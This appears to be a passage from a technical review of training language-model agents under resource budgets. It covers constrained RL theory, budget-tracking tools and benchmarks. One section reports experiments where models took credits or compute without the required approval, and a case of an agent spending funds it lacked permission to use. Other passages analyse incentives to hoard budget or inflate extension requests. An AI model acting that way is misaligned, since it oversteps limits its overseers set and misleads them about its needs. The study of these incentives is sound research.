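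Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, for constrained problems in general, the average over the run meets the limits and comes close to the best reward. The proof assumes that some policy is strictly within the limits, that the costs and rewards are bounded, and that the program's cost estimates are right on average. The theorem doesn't cover the policy at any one moment, and in their example of the two regions the policy kept switching between extremes, neither of which met the requirements. Drawing at random from all the past policies would recover the optimum, but for a neural network that means storing every version of its parameters, which they call impractical.

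Real training changes the policy gradually, which produces a different kind of oscillation. In the example, suppose p changes at a rate proportional to 0.3 − 8λ, and λ at a rate proportional to the excess cost, 8p − 4. When p has fallen to 0.5, the cost is exactly at the limit, but λ has been rising for as long as the agent was over its limit and is now above 0.0375, so p keeps falling. By the time λ is back at 0.0375, the agent is well under its limit, so λ keeps falling too. As long as λ stays above 0 and p stays between 0 and 1, these are the equations of a swing without friction, and the oscillation never dies out.

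The relative speed of the policy and multiplier updates also matters. The 2020 blog post simulates a one-state problem with two actions, where the right answer is to take each half the time. When the multiplier moves faster than the policy, the policy oscillates slowly and widely before settling at one half. When the multiplier moves more slowly, the policy keeps swinging between its extremes. The post notes that nearly all published two-speed methods use the slower multiplier. That choice is reasonable when the best policy changes smoothly with the price, as it does when tasks vary in difficulty, but it fails when the best policy changes abruptly.

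### Damping the swings

The standard update adds up all past excesses, which engineers call integral control. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Stooke and colleagues with the observation that this accumulation makes costs oscillate around the budget. Their remedy was to control the multiplier with a PID controller, the proportional-integral-derivative device that also runs thermostats and cruise control:

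λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × sum of past excesses + K_D × recent rise in cost)

The proportional term provides the missing damping. As the agent's cost falls towards the limit, this part of the price shrinks with the excess, which eases the pressure on the agent before its cost overshoots. The derivative term raises the price when costs are climbing, even if they are still under the limit. If the system settles, the excess is zero and costs are steady, so only the accumulated term remains, and in the example it must equal 0.0375. The controller therefore changes how training reaches the right price, but not the price itself. It does not guarantee that training will settle, or that costs will stay within the limit meanwhile.

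It also has three constants to tune, and noise makes tuning them harder. At the example's optimum, each rollout costs 2 or 10 with equal probability, so the average over a batch of 64 rollouts has a standard error of 0.5. A controller that reacts strongly to the latest excess or its latest change will partly react to chance.

The augmented Lagrangian, an older idea from optimisation, gets similar friction by adding a penalty on the square of the excess:

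L = E[R] − λ × excess − (β/2) × excess²

In the example, the best policy at a given λ then has an excess of (0.0375 − λ)/β, provided this value lies between −4 and 4. With β = 0.01 and λ = 0.03, the excess is 0.75 and the average cost is 6.75, whereas a plain price of 0.03 would have given an average cost of 10. At λ = 0.0375 the excess is zero, and the squared term breaks the tie, so half and half is the only best policy.

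Recent theory uses this to obtain guarantees for the last policy, which is the one a developer keeps. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) aims to make the last policy converge, instead of the average of all policies. Its method must solve an optimisation problem almost exactly in each round, with an error that shrinks as 1/t² in round t. Training a language model with one noisy gradient step per round falls far short of that accuracy. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) instead obtains a last-policy guarantee by adding a regularising term to the Lagrangian and updating the multiplier only after updating the policy.

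### Two methods from robotics

A different worry about primal-dual training is that the agent may break the limit for a long time before the price catches up. That matters most for robots, which can do damage while they learn. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, therefore has no running multiplier. At each update it looks for the policy that most improves the reward, among those close to the current policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, and it calculates the necessary multiplier afresh. If an update of this kind exists and the algorithm solves for it exactly, the next policy's expected cost is at most

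d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the largest permitted change in the policy, γ is the discount factor, and ε measures how much, in the worst state, the new policy's choices change expected future costs.

That worst-case bound is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it permits an excess of about 1,400 times ε. Without discounting, as in Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the denominator is zero and there is no bound. The practical algorithm also approximates the exact problem and estimates costs from samples. When no nearby policy looks acceptable, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. Some tests added a safety margin by also charging the agent for the predicted risk of entering an unsafe state.

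CPO performed much better than the bound suggests. Achiam and colleagues tested it on two tasks, running in a circle and collecting apples while avoiding bombs, with three kinds of simulated body. CPO brought costs almost exactly to the limit, whereas a primal-dual method with equivalent policy updates often over- or under-corrected. In one run, the primal-dual robot roughly respected its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run properly and its costs rose faster than the multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward. The policies were small networks with thousands of parameters, and each task had one limit, so the results are better evidence of the method's dynamics than of how it would behave at the scale of a language model.

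Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), from Tessler and colleagues, keeps the running multiplier but applies the charge at every step, so the network that predicts future reward can also predict future charges. They prove that training converges to a policy within the limit if rewards are bounded and the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. The proof also needs a strong assumption, that any policy whose charges can't be reduced by small changes is already within the limit. The theorem does not guarantee that training finds the best policy within the limit.

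In the torque tests, RCPO finished within the 25% limit on three robots and slightly above it, at 25.2% to 26.7%, on three others. On HalfCheetah it earned a reward of 1,547, far more than the heavily penalised version. Walker2d, a walking robot, used 24.6% of its torque and earned 3,364 without any penalty. The limit was not binding, so by complementary slackness the multiplier should have fallen to zero. Under RCPO, however, the robot used 25.2% and earned 592. An adjustable penalty can still do harm if the agent settles into poor habits while the penalty is high.

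### Putting the balance in the state

The policies so far choose without knowing what they have already spent. If the agent can see its remaining budget, it can continue a promising search when it has plenty left and stop when it does not. The program does this by adding a balance to the state and reducing it after every action:

remaining budget ← remaining budget − cost of the action

Carrara and colleagues developed budgeted MDPs in 2019 to train a single policy for a range of budgets. Lamb and colleagues note that the budgeted-MDP guarantee applies to expected cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the budget on individual tasks.

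Sauté RL, a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues, uses the same kind of balance to aim for a limit that holds in every rollout. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) describes the method as giving the ordinary reward while the balance is at least zero and a reward of minus infinity when it is below zero. Any policy with any chance of overspending is then worse than every policy with none, so the best policy overspends with probability zero, provided that such a policy exists. A training program has to use a finite penalty, which weakens this result. If an extra search has a 1% chance of overspending and raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points, the agent will still make it unless the penalty is more than 5 times the reward for success. An agent also can't be certain of staying within a budget if it can't foresee how much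 of the budget an action will use, as when it opens a page of unknown length, so a limit that must never fail needs an outside program that refuses such actions.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) separates the effects of showing an agent its remaining budget and penalizing it for overspending. In a grid world, the agent needed both to perform well within its limit. In a driving simulation, an agent that saw its remaining budget but faced no penalty learned to be safe, though it was more cautious than necessary.

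Limits on each run also preserve Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan should be optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that when the limit is on expected frequencies instead, the only optimal policy can break this rule.

A balance can help with average limits too, if the agent carries it from one task to the next. Yu and colleagues add the accumulated excess z, in effect a debt, to the state, and charge the agent for increasing it through a function Φ:

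reward = task reward + Φ(z before the action) − Φ(z after the action)

Φ is zero when there is no debt, grows with the square of a small debt, and grows linearly once the debt is large. In the two-method example, with a limit of 6, the expensive method adds 4 to the debt and the cheap one subtracts 4. Suppose Φ(4) is 0.2 and Φ(8) is 0.6. With no debt, the expensive method is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the cheap one 0.6. With a debt of 4, the expensive method is worth 0.9 − (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5, and the cheap one, which gets the earlier charge back, is worth 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. An agent that takes the better option each time therefore alternates between the two, uses 6 on average and succeeds 75% of the time. It doesn't need to randomise or face a changing price, because the current debt determines which method is worth more.

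They prove that, over T steps, both the total excess and the reward lost relative to the best policy grow roughly as √T. If a run is a hundred times as long, the bound on the total excess is ten times as large, and the bound on the average excess per step is a tenth as large. The theorem assumes a finite set of states, known rewards and costs, and a known margin by which some policy can stay under the limit. Language agents don't fully meet any of these conditions, and they would need a way to carry the debt between conversations. Still, the proof suggests that a fixed reward can replace an adjustable price when the state includes the right information.

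### One limit for many budgets

A developer who wants an agent to obey whatever budget a user states has to train it on many budgets. A single limit on average resource use across all of them can teach the agent to ignore the tight ones. Suppose half the prompts state a budget of 2 and half a budget of 20, and the developer requires only that average use not exceed the average budget of 11. The agent can use the high-resource method on every task. It then averages 10, satisfies the limit and succeeds 90% of the time, but it exceeds every budget of 2. An agent that respected each budget would use the low-resource method on the tight half and succeed only 75% of the time. The training objective therefore rewards the agent for exceeding tight budgets, because the unused part of the generous budgets offsets the excess.

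Measuring cost as a fraction of each budget reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An expensive rollout is then 400% over a budget of 2 and 50% under a budget of 20. If the two budgets are equally common, the unused half of each generous budget offsets enough overspending for the agent to break the tight budget one time in eight and still meet the average limit. A pooled limit on how often the agent overspends has the same weakness. If at most 10% of all rollouts may exceed their budgets, the agent can exceed the tight budget 20% of the time and the generous one never.

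The remedy is to set a separate limit for each budget, so that underspending on one cannot offset overspending on another. Each limit then needs its own multiplier, as in two of the rewards Lamb and colleagues set up for language agents. In the example, the multiplier for the budget of 20 would fall to zero, because even the expensive method costs only 10. The multiplier for the budget of 2 would have to stay at 0.0375 or higher to keep the agent from using the expensive method.

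## When a limited agent gains by obtaining more

A limit on a resource can give an agent a reason to obtain more of it. In the two-method example with an average limit of 6, the multiplier is 0.0375, so one more unit of budget raises the success rate by 3.75 percentage points. If obtaining that unit reduced the agent's reward by 0.02, it would still gain 0.0175 overall.

A charge for use applies when the agent spends a unit, while a charge for acquisition applies when the agent obtains one, even if it never spends it.

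### What an extra unit is worth

When the limit d is between 2 and 10, the best success rate in the example is

V(d) = 0.6 + 0.0375 × (d − 2)

Above 10 it stays at 0.9. An agent with a limit of 6 should therefore accept extra units at any cost below 0.0375 each until it has 10, and accept no cost for units beyond that.

Now suppose the cheap method also succeeds 90% of the time. The agent always uses it, spends 2 of its 6 units and gains nothing from a seventh. Complementary slackness puts both cases in one equation:

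λ × (d − average cost) = 0

In the original example this is 0.0375 × (6 − 6), and in the new one it is 0 × (6 − 2). So for an ideal optimiser, the limit makes extra resources valuable only when the tasks need them.

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) proves the general result for constrained MDPs. Relaxing a limit never lowers the best achievable reward, each further relaxation of the same size adds no more than the one before, and the multiplier is the rate at which the best reward rises as the limit is relaxed. In the earlier variant of the example, where tasks vary evenly in difficulty, an extra unit is worth 0.0375 at a limit of 6, about 0.019 at 8 and nothing at 10.

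Under a hard cap, the gains can come in jumps. With a cap of 6, three extra units are useless, but a fourth lets the agent finish the 10-unit method and raises its success rate from 60% to 90%. A block of four is therefore worth 0.3 to the agent, or 0.075 per unit, which is twice the multiplier under the average limit.

Charging the agent for each unit it uses makes extra budget less valuable. If the agent pays 0.03 per unit, an extra unit under the average limit is worth only 0.0375 − 0.03 = 0.0075, and at a price of 0.0375 or more it is worth nothing. But the price doesn't deter the agent from obtaining units it can use without being charged by the meter.

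The argument assumes, above all, that the agent's reward covers only this episode, because a unit with no value now may be valuable later. It also assumes that the agent has no other use for spare budget, such as trading it for something the meter doesn't count, and that obtaining more has no side effects beyond its stated cost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that adding to an agent's options for free never lowers the best value it can achieve, but that real acquisition can take time or provoke a response.

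Even under these assumptions, an agent has no reason to refuse a free unit whose value is zero, because taking it and leaving it earn the same reward. A small charge for acquiring the unit makes leaving it the better choice.

### Refusing, selling and granting extensions

The simplest design allows no extensions, so an agent at its limit would still benefit from an extra unit but has no permitted way to get one. This works only if the accounting is sound. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for language-model agents, lets one agent hand over work to another along with part of its budget, and deducts that part from the first agent's allowance. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so a transfer of −4 units from a budget of 6 would have left the first agent with 10. The next version fixed the error.

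A developer can instead sell extensions. Ding and colleagues let the training program choose the policy and the limit together, and the developer sets a cost for relaxing the limit. It is best to relax the limit until the price of a little more budget equals the multiplier. An agent that buys budget during a task would make the same comparison. At a flat price of 0.02 per unit in the two-method example, it buys four units, pays 0.08 and succeeds 90% of the time, for a net reward of 0.82 instead of 0.75. If x extra units cost 0.0075x² in total, the price of the next small amount is 0.015x. This price reaches the multiplier, 0.0375, at x = 2.5, so the agent stops buying there. A rising price can therefore hold purchases down without another fixed limit.

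Granting extensions on request requires an estimate of what the agent needs. *BAGEN* (2026), a test of budget awareness, prompts an agent partway through a task to judge whether it can finish within its token limit and, if so, to give the narrowest range it can for the tokens it still needs. A developer could base extensions on such estimates, but the agent gains by exaggerating if larger estimates bring larger grants and there is no penalty for unused units.

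Suppose an agent needs either 2 or 6 more units to finish, with equal probability. Finishing would add 0.1 to its reward, and the price is 0.02 per unit.

| Charge applies to | Expected gain from requesting 2 | Expected gain from requesting 6 | Better request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units used | 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 | 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02 | 6 |
| Units granted | 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01 | 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 | 2 |

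Charging the agent for the units it uses, rather than the units it is granted, makes the larger request better because the agent is then charged for the last four units only when it needs them instead of every time.

### When unused budget carries over

If unused budget lapses at the end of each task, an agent gains nothing by finishing with some left. If it carries over, saving becomes a way to accumulate. Suppose the agent in the original example gets 6 new units for each task and can never spend more than its balance:

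| Task | Brought forward | Available | Method | Used | Carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | Cheap | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | Expensive | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | Cheap | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | Expensive | 10 | 0 |

The agent's success rate averages 75% with carry-over, compared with 60% if unused units lapse. Carry-over turns a hard cap on each task into something close to an average limit. The four units saved on the first task don't help with that task, but they raise the chance of success on the second by 30 percentage points.

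The reserve can grow much larger when some tasks need far more than others. Suppose the agent receives 6 units per task and the cheap method always solves routine tasks for 2, but an occasional task takes 86. Over 20 routine tasks the agent can save 80 units, which, with the 6 it receives for the large task, are just enough to complete it. An agent rewarded for one task at a time would have no use for more than 6 units on a routine task. An agent rewarded for the whole series benefits from every unit it saves, and equally from every unit it obtains some other way. If still larger tasks may come, it may never have a reserve that is certain to be enough. The developer can cap the balance, but a cap of 50 would prevent the agent from completing the 86-unit task.

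The value of saving resources for later tasks affects what an agent learns only if the reward includes those tasks. If GRPO scores each task separately, a rollout that leaves 4 units unused gets no credit for how those units help later.

Carry-over within a single episode is easier to justify, because the reserve disappears when the task ends. *PORA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a bank of 8,192 reasoning tokens for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a small controller grants either 128 or 1,024 tokens. If each grant is deducted in full, 20 short grants use 2,560 tokens, leaving enough to raise six of them to 1,024.

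To train the controller, Yan and colleagues restart the task twice from the same point, once with a short allowance and once with a long one, and compare the outcomes. The controller then grants the long allowance only if its predicted benefit exceeds a charge for the pressure on the remaining budget. That charge falls to zero at the last decision because no later rounds remain. In three tests of an agent's use of memory, the controller beat a fixed short allowance every time and a fixed long allowance twice. The largest gain was on vector memory, where it succeeded 81.3% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the short allowance and 74.8% for the long one. These results show that moving budget between rounds can help, but they don't show that a model learns to hoard, because the language model itself was not retrained.

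In other models, the agent can obtain resources as well as save them. In *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (2023), a mathematical study of repeated choice, an action can use up a resource or restore it. An action that earns no reward itself can then be worth taking because it restores resources that later actions need. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that would earn money, store it and pay for its own computing. It would accumulate money by design, since it could not keep running otherwise.

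### Where the theory of resource-taking fits

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's formal model, which the safety argument drew on, an agent can take resources from one region of its universe and use them in another, with no separate charge for holding them. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action that produces resources in a region without permanently using any. If a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal strategy and the agent is indifferent to that region, then some optimal strategy takes resources there, even if the agent doesn't need them. This is the tie that arises when a limit doesn't bind. Their stronger result, that every optimal strategy takes the resources, also requires that the resources make a better outcome possible, which corresponds to a positive multiplier.

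Their "Bit Universe" illustrates the difference. Each region is a row of m bits. The agent gains a unit of energy by destroying a bit, uses a unit to flip one, and wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. If the other regions contain at least m zeros, every optimal strategy destroys all or all but one of the bits in a region the agent is indifferent to. But suppose that region has four bits and the other regions contain only two zeros. Destroying two bits provides enough energy for both flips, and the agent gains nothing from the remaining two, so an optimal agent can destroy them or leave them alone.

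A single task with a clear finish is like the smaller case, and a goal that can always use more resources is like the larger one. Carrying resources over to later tasks moves an agent towards the larger case, because the agent then has future tasks to supply as well as the present one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's threshold for an agent that does care about the region works like a one-off charge for acquiring resources. Four extra units are worth 0.15 to the agent with an average limit of 6, so a penalty of 0.2 for taking them would stop it, but a penalty of 0.1 would not. They warn that these conclusions about an ideal optimiser may have little bearing on which strategies a practical algorithm finds.

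### Experiments with agents that could obtain more

The closest experiments gave existing models the chance to obtain more resources. Those models had not been trained under a resource limit, so the experiments can't show whether such training creates a motive to acquire more.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget was running short. The agent could reduce its services and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the approval that policy required. In another, it could ask for more computing quota or submit its job through an account it had not been assigned. Across all seven tasks, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these.

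Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, but telling the agent that success was critical had no comparable effect. This fits the idea that agents take more when they need it to finish, and it means that refusing every extension can make an unauthorised one more attractive. However, the increase is an average over all seven tasks, some of which concerned shutdown or memory instead of budgets. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a similar case, in which an internal OpenAI research model lacked the funds its task required and spent test tokens it had no permission to use.

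Models seldom seem to take extra resources or access when they can do a task without them. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models 2,800 system-administration tasks of this kind. They counted several behaviours as power-seeking, including acquiring unneeded resources and resisting shutdown, and estimated rates from zero to about 5% per model. Such low rates could come from either an ideal optimiser with nothing to gain or a model that follows its instructions about permissions.

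*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulates five small models that spend energy on every token, earn it by answering questions and keep their balance from round to round. When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units for each unit spent and lasted all 30 rounds. The two larger models earned 0.55 and 0.38 units and ran out of energy in every run. Because the prompt made energy the goal, the experiment cannot show whether agents would gather it to achieve a different goal.

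It does show agents misjudging the value of extra budget. When the goal was to raise the group's total energy, agents made 59 donations to the two larger models over five runs, mostly to revive them. Those models earned back only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent, so on average the donations reduced the group's total.

Models can also undervalue extra budget. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) included 115 questions that an agent could answer only by paying for a costly research tool, and GPT-5.4 used it on none of them. When a separate test raised the budget from below the cost of such a tool to above it, the share of runs in which the model paid for one rose only from 0% to 3%. A model that doesn't recognise when a costly action would help has little reason to seek the budget for it, so rarely seeking more budget is not by itself evidence of frugality.

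## What models do with a budget before they are trained on one

A developer who wants an economical agent can state a budget in the prompt, show the agent its balance as it works, or stop it when the budget runs out. These measures don't change the model, so they are the baseline that budget training has to beat.

### Larger allowances and visible balances

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested search agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 hard web-search questions. When they raised the limit from 10 uses of each tool to 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose only from 10.3% to 12.6%. At a limit of 50, the agent ran out of searches on fewer than 1% of questions. It usually stopped because it had settled on an answer or concluded that it was stuck.

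A larger budget helps when the old one was limiting the model. On 500 software-repair tasks, Gemini 3 Flash used an average of 46 of its 50 permitted calls and solved 36.8%. With a limit of 60 calls it solved 53.2%, and with 70 it solved 63.0%. Each extra permitted call added about 1.6 percentage points between 50 and 60 calls and about 1.0 between 60 and 70. The theory of the multiplier predicts this falling return.

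Their Budget Tracker is a short text that the program adds after each tool result, stating how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. It improved results on all three kinds of task they tried:

| Task and model | Call limit | Success without tracker | Success with tracker | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 per tool | 10.3% | 12.8% | 5.2¢ | 6.8¢ |
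| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 in all | 47.8% | 55.5% | 2.6¢ | 2.7¢ |
| Customer service, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 in all | 59.0% | 63.2% | 2.9¢ | 3.0¢ |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 50 in all | 36.8% | 55.4% | 18.5¢ | 18.9¢ |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Flash | 70 in all | 63.0% | 70.0% | 21.6¢ | 23.3¢ |

At every limit in the table, the agent with the tracker spent more than the agent without it. Liu, Wang and colleagues report a 31% saving, but it comes from comparing an agent with the tracker and 10 uses of each tool (12.8% correct at 6.8 cents) with an agent that had no tracker and 100 uses of each (12.6% at 9.9 cents). The tracker helped agents use an allowance well, but it didn't make them frugal. It also came with advice on how to behave at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of the resources, so the gains may not all come from seeing the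 balance.

The costs for search and customer service include tokens and tool fees of 0.1 cents for each search or page visit. For the search agent with the limit of 100, those fees were only 1.6 of the 9.9 cents.

BATS, a more elaborate system from the same team, makes the agent keep a checklist of leads and adjust it to the remaining budget. When the agent proposes an answer, BATS checks it against each clue in the question. It accepts the answer, continues the search, or abandons the line of inquiry and starts again from a short summary. It keeps making new attempts until one tool's allowance runs out, and then a judge model picks the best answer. With 100 uses of each tool, BATS raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. A version that stopped at the first accepted answer scored 18.7%, so about half the gain came from the further attempts.

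### Can models forecast their own spending?

An agent that knows its remaining budget still has to judge whether it is enough. *BAGEN* tested this judgment in Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. The four test environments were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; Search-R1, which requires linked searches; SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks; and Warehouse, which simulates 24 weeks of stock management with limits on money, time and storage.

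Each model first did the task with no limit while the researchers recorded its costs. They then replayed the record and asked the model, at each turn, whether it could still finish within the budget and how much more it would spend. Asking afterwards kept the tokens used for forecasting out of the cost of the task. For successful runs, they scored each forecast range as

score = 1 − (width of the range / true remaining cost)

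or zero if the range missed the true cost, was wider than that cost, or the model had called the task impossible. If 1,000 tokens remained, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 would score 0.8 and one of 500 to 1,500 would score nothing.

The models' ranges contained the true cost at most 50.2% of the time, which was Gemini's rate on Warehouse. In every environment, all five models underestimated their remaining costs more often than they overestimated them. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

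At the first turn of Warehouse, Opus and Sonnet both had a feasibility score of 33.3%. Half the Warehouse targets were reachable, so a model would get exactly that score by giving the same answer every time. Over all turns, Opus scored 63.2% and Sonnet 64.9%. A simple program that multiplied the average cost per turn by the number of turns left often forecast money as well as the models did, although the models usually did better on storage.

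Success at a task was a poor guide to budget awareness. *BAGEN* reports a correlation of about 0.35 but is inconsistent about which two measures it relates. In its published results, the correlation between a model's success rate and how often its predicted ranges contained the true cost is about 0.44 across the 15 combinations of model and environment that have a success rate. Without Qwen, the weakest model in every environment with a success rate, the correlation is about zero. A very weak model may therefore be bad at both the task and forecasting, but among the four stronger models, those that succeeded more often did not forecast more accurately.

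Even poor forecasts can reduce token use. If a program had stopped each run the first time the model predicted that the task was impossible, it would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If failed runs use half of all tokens, the saving is 14% to 32% of the total, minus the tokens used to ask for a forecast at every turn.

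### Choosing the cheaper route

*CostBench* (Jiayu Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can find the cheapest way to do a task, which is a different skill from forecasting a cost. It gave models travel-planning tasks with a fixed sequence of steps. Each step had its own tool, and composite tools performed several consecutive steps for slightly more or less than the separate tools would cost together. For example, if three steps cost 20, 18 and 22, and composite tools cost 35 for the first two and 43 for the last two, the cheapest route is to use the first composite tool and then the separate tool for the third step, for a total of 57. Using three separate tools would cost 60, and using the other composite tool would bring the total to 63.

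If a composite tool exists for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task, a five-step task can be completed with 15 different tool sequences and an eight-step task with 127. GPT-5 chose the cheapest sequence in 95.5% of five-step tasks and 74.8% of eight-step tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 83.7% to 35.2%.

The models were less wasteful than those figures suggest. Each step costs between 15 and 25, so an eight-step task costs roughly 160. If the reported cost gap is in the same units, GPT-5 overspent by an average of 0.3, or about 0.2%, mostly through redundant calls. Models also did better when the routes differed more. A developer who needs the exact minimum cost can calculate it with a standard shortest-path algorithm.

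Price changes caused more trouble. When Jiayu Liu and colleagues changed prices partway through a task without explicitly announcing it, GPT-5's rate of exact matches fell by about 20 percentage points, and to 34.9% in the hardest setting. Part of the drop probably occurred because GPT-5 didn't detect the change, which a developer can address by announcing new prices.

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. A newer test, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), took 106 tasks that all five of its models could already solve and added alternative tools at different prices. Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 91% correct and had the lowest average cost, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made more mistakes and spent much more.

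A model may also understand how to save a budget but not do so while working. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) gave agents a stream of 60 items of eight types, three common and five rare. An agent could invest in only three types, and each investment paid off whenever that type appeared, so the best strategy was to wait until a type recurred before investing in it. In one version, the items were coloured balls to keep or pass. In others, they were mathematics problems, and investing meant claiming a type, writing code that nobody checked, or writing a script that had to work. The table gives the share of each model's investments made the first time it saw a type, so lower is better.

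| Model | Coloured balls | Claiming a problem type | Writing unchecked code | Writing a working script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

Every version used the same 24 sequences, so the difference comes from the form of the task. Opus waited for evidence before choosing a ball but started writing a script for the first problem it saw. Wang and Xu also trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the ball game. The model's share of premature investments fell from 74% to 6%. It did just as well when coins or arrows replaced the balls, but its decisions about scripts did not improve.

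### Enforcing a limit from outside

A program that refuses unaffordable calls can guarantee a limit on tool fees, but it can also leave an agent with half an answer and no money. INTENT, a planner from Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, tries to prevent that by looking ahead before each call:

1. The agent proposes a call, and a separate model simulates the rest of the agent's plan as if every call returned what the agent wanted.
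2. The planner divides the price of each call by its estimated chance of success, to allow for retries.
3. It permits the call if the agent can afford it now and the adjusted total, multiplied by a caution factor, fits the remaining budget. Otherwise it shows the agent the simulated plan and asks for another proposal.

Suppose 40 units remain and the plan needs two calls, one priced at 10 with a 50% chance of success and another at 15 with a 75% chance. Each has an adjusted cost of 20, for a total of 40, so with a caution factor of 1 the planner allows the first call. If the second call were priced at 18, the adjusted total would be 44 and the planner would block the first call, even though the listed prices add up to only 28.

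Liu, Tian and colleagues tested agents on 765 tasks with a budget of 50 and tools priced at random between 5 and 50 per call. They counted a task as solved only if the agent stayed within budget.

| Control | GPT-4.1 mini: over budget | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | GPT-5 nano: over budget | GPT-5 nano: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 65.5% | 19.1% | 75.3% | 18.1% |
| Prices and spending shown | 32.8% | 30.9% | 12.4% | 48.5% |
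| Tree search that drops unaffordable branches | 0% | 44.9% | 0% | 57.2% |
| INTENT | 0% | 63.8% | 0% | 76.0% |

Showing agents the prices helped a lot but did not guarantee that they stayed within budget. The simpler search did guarantee this, so INTENT's advantage over that search is that its agents solved more tasks. In the same experiment, BATS solved about 53% of tasks with either model, fewer than the simpler search solved with GPT-5 nano. Both models are small and date from 2025, and stronger models may need less supervision.

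INTENT doesn't retrain the agent, but the developer has to train the model that simulates tools, using a few thousand records of past calls. INTENT also used about three times as many tokens as the agents that were only shown prices. The budget covered only tool fees, so the control system shifted costs to tokens, which the budget didn't count.

*Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes another planner, which uses no training. One model proposes steps along several branches and rates the progress of each. The program then chooses a branch with probability proportional to its rating raised to the power 1/r, where r is the fraction of the budget left. If two branches are rated 0.8 and 0.4, the program chooses the higher-rated one 67% of the time with a full budget and 94% of the time with a quarter left. The agent therefore explores early and later concentrates on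 its highest-rated branch. On four sets of multi-step questions, this method with a small budget beat independent parallel attempts with four times the budget.

### Effort settings and countdowns in commercial models

Developers of commercial models mostly let users choose an effort level instead of setting a numerical budget. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation lists five levels, from low to max, which affect reasoning, replies and tool calls. The default is high on most Claude models and medium on Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page also lists five levels, and Moonshot AI offers three for Kimi K3, with the highest as the default.

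A lower effort level can shift work to the user. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, at lower effort Claude reads fewer files, checks less of its work, and tends to ask the user for context instead of using tokens to find it.

Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature closer to the Budget Tracker. Anthropic offered the feature in beta on four models in mid-2026. The developer sets a total budget of at least 20,000 tokens, and the model sees a countdown as it works. The limit is advisory, so the model may exceed it to finish an action. A separate setting imposes a hard limit on the output of each request. If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task or deliver only part of it.

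The countdown counts each new piece of text only once, so it doesn't measure the bill. In the earlier example of a 30-turn conversation, it would fall by about 30,000 tokens while the model processed 465,000 prompt tokens.

Anthropic's guide to task budgets and Moonshot AI's guide to effort explain how to use these settings, but not how the companies trained their models to respond to them. A commercial model that paces itself well may therefore already have been trained on budgets. Its results are a baseline for further training, but they aren't evidence of how a model behaves without any budget training.

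### When training is worth its cost

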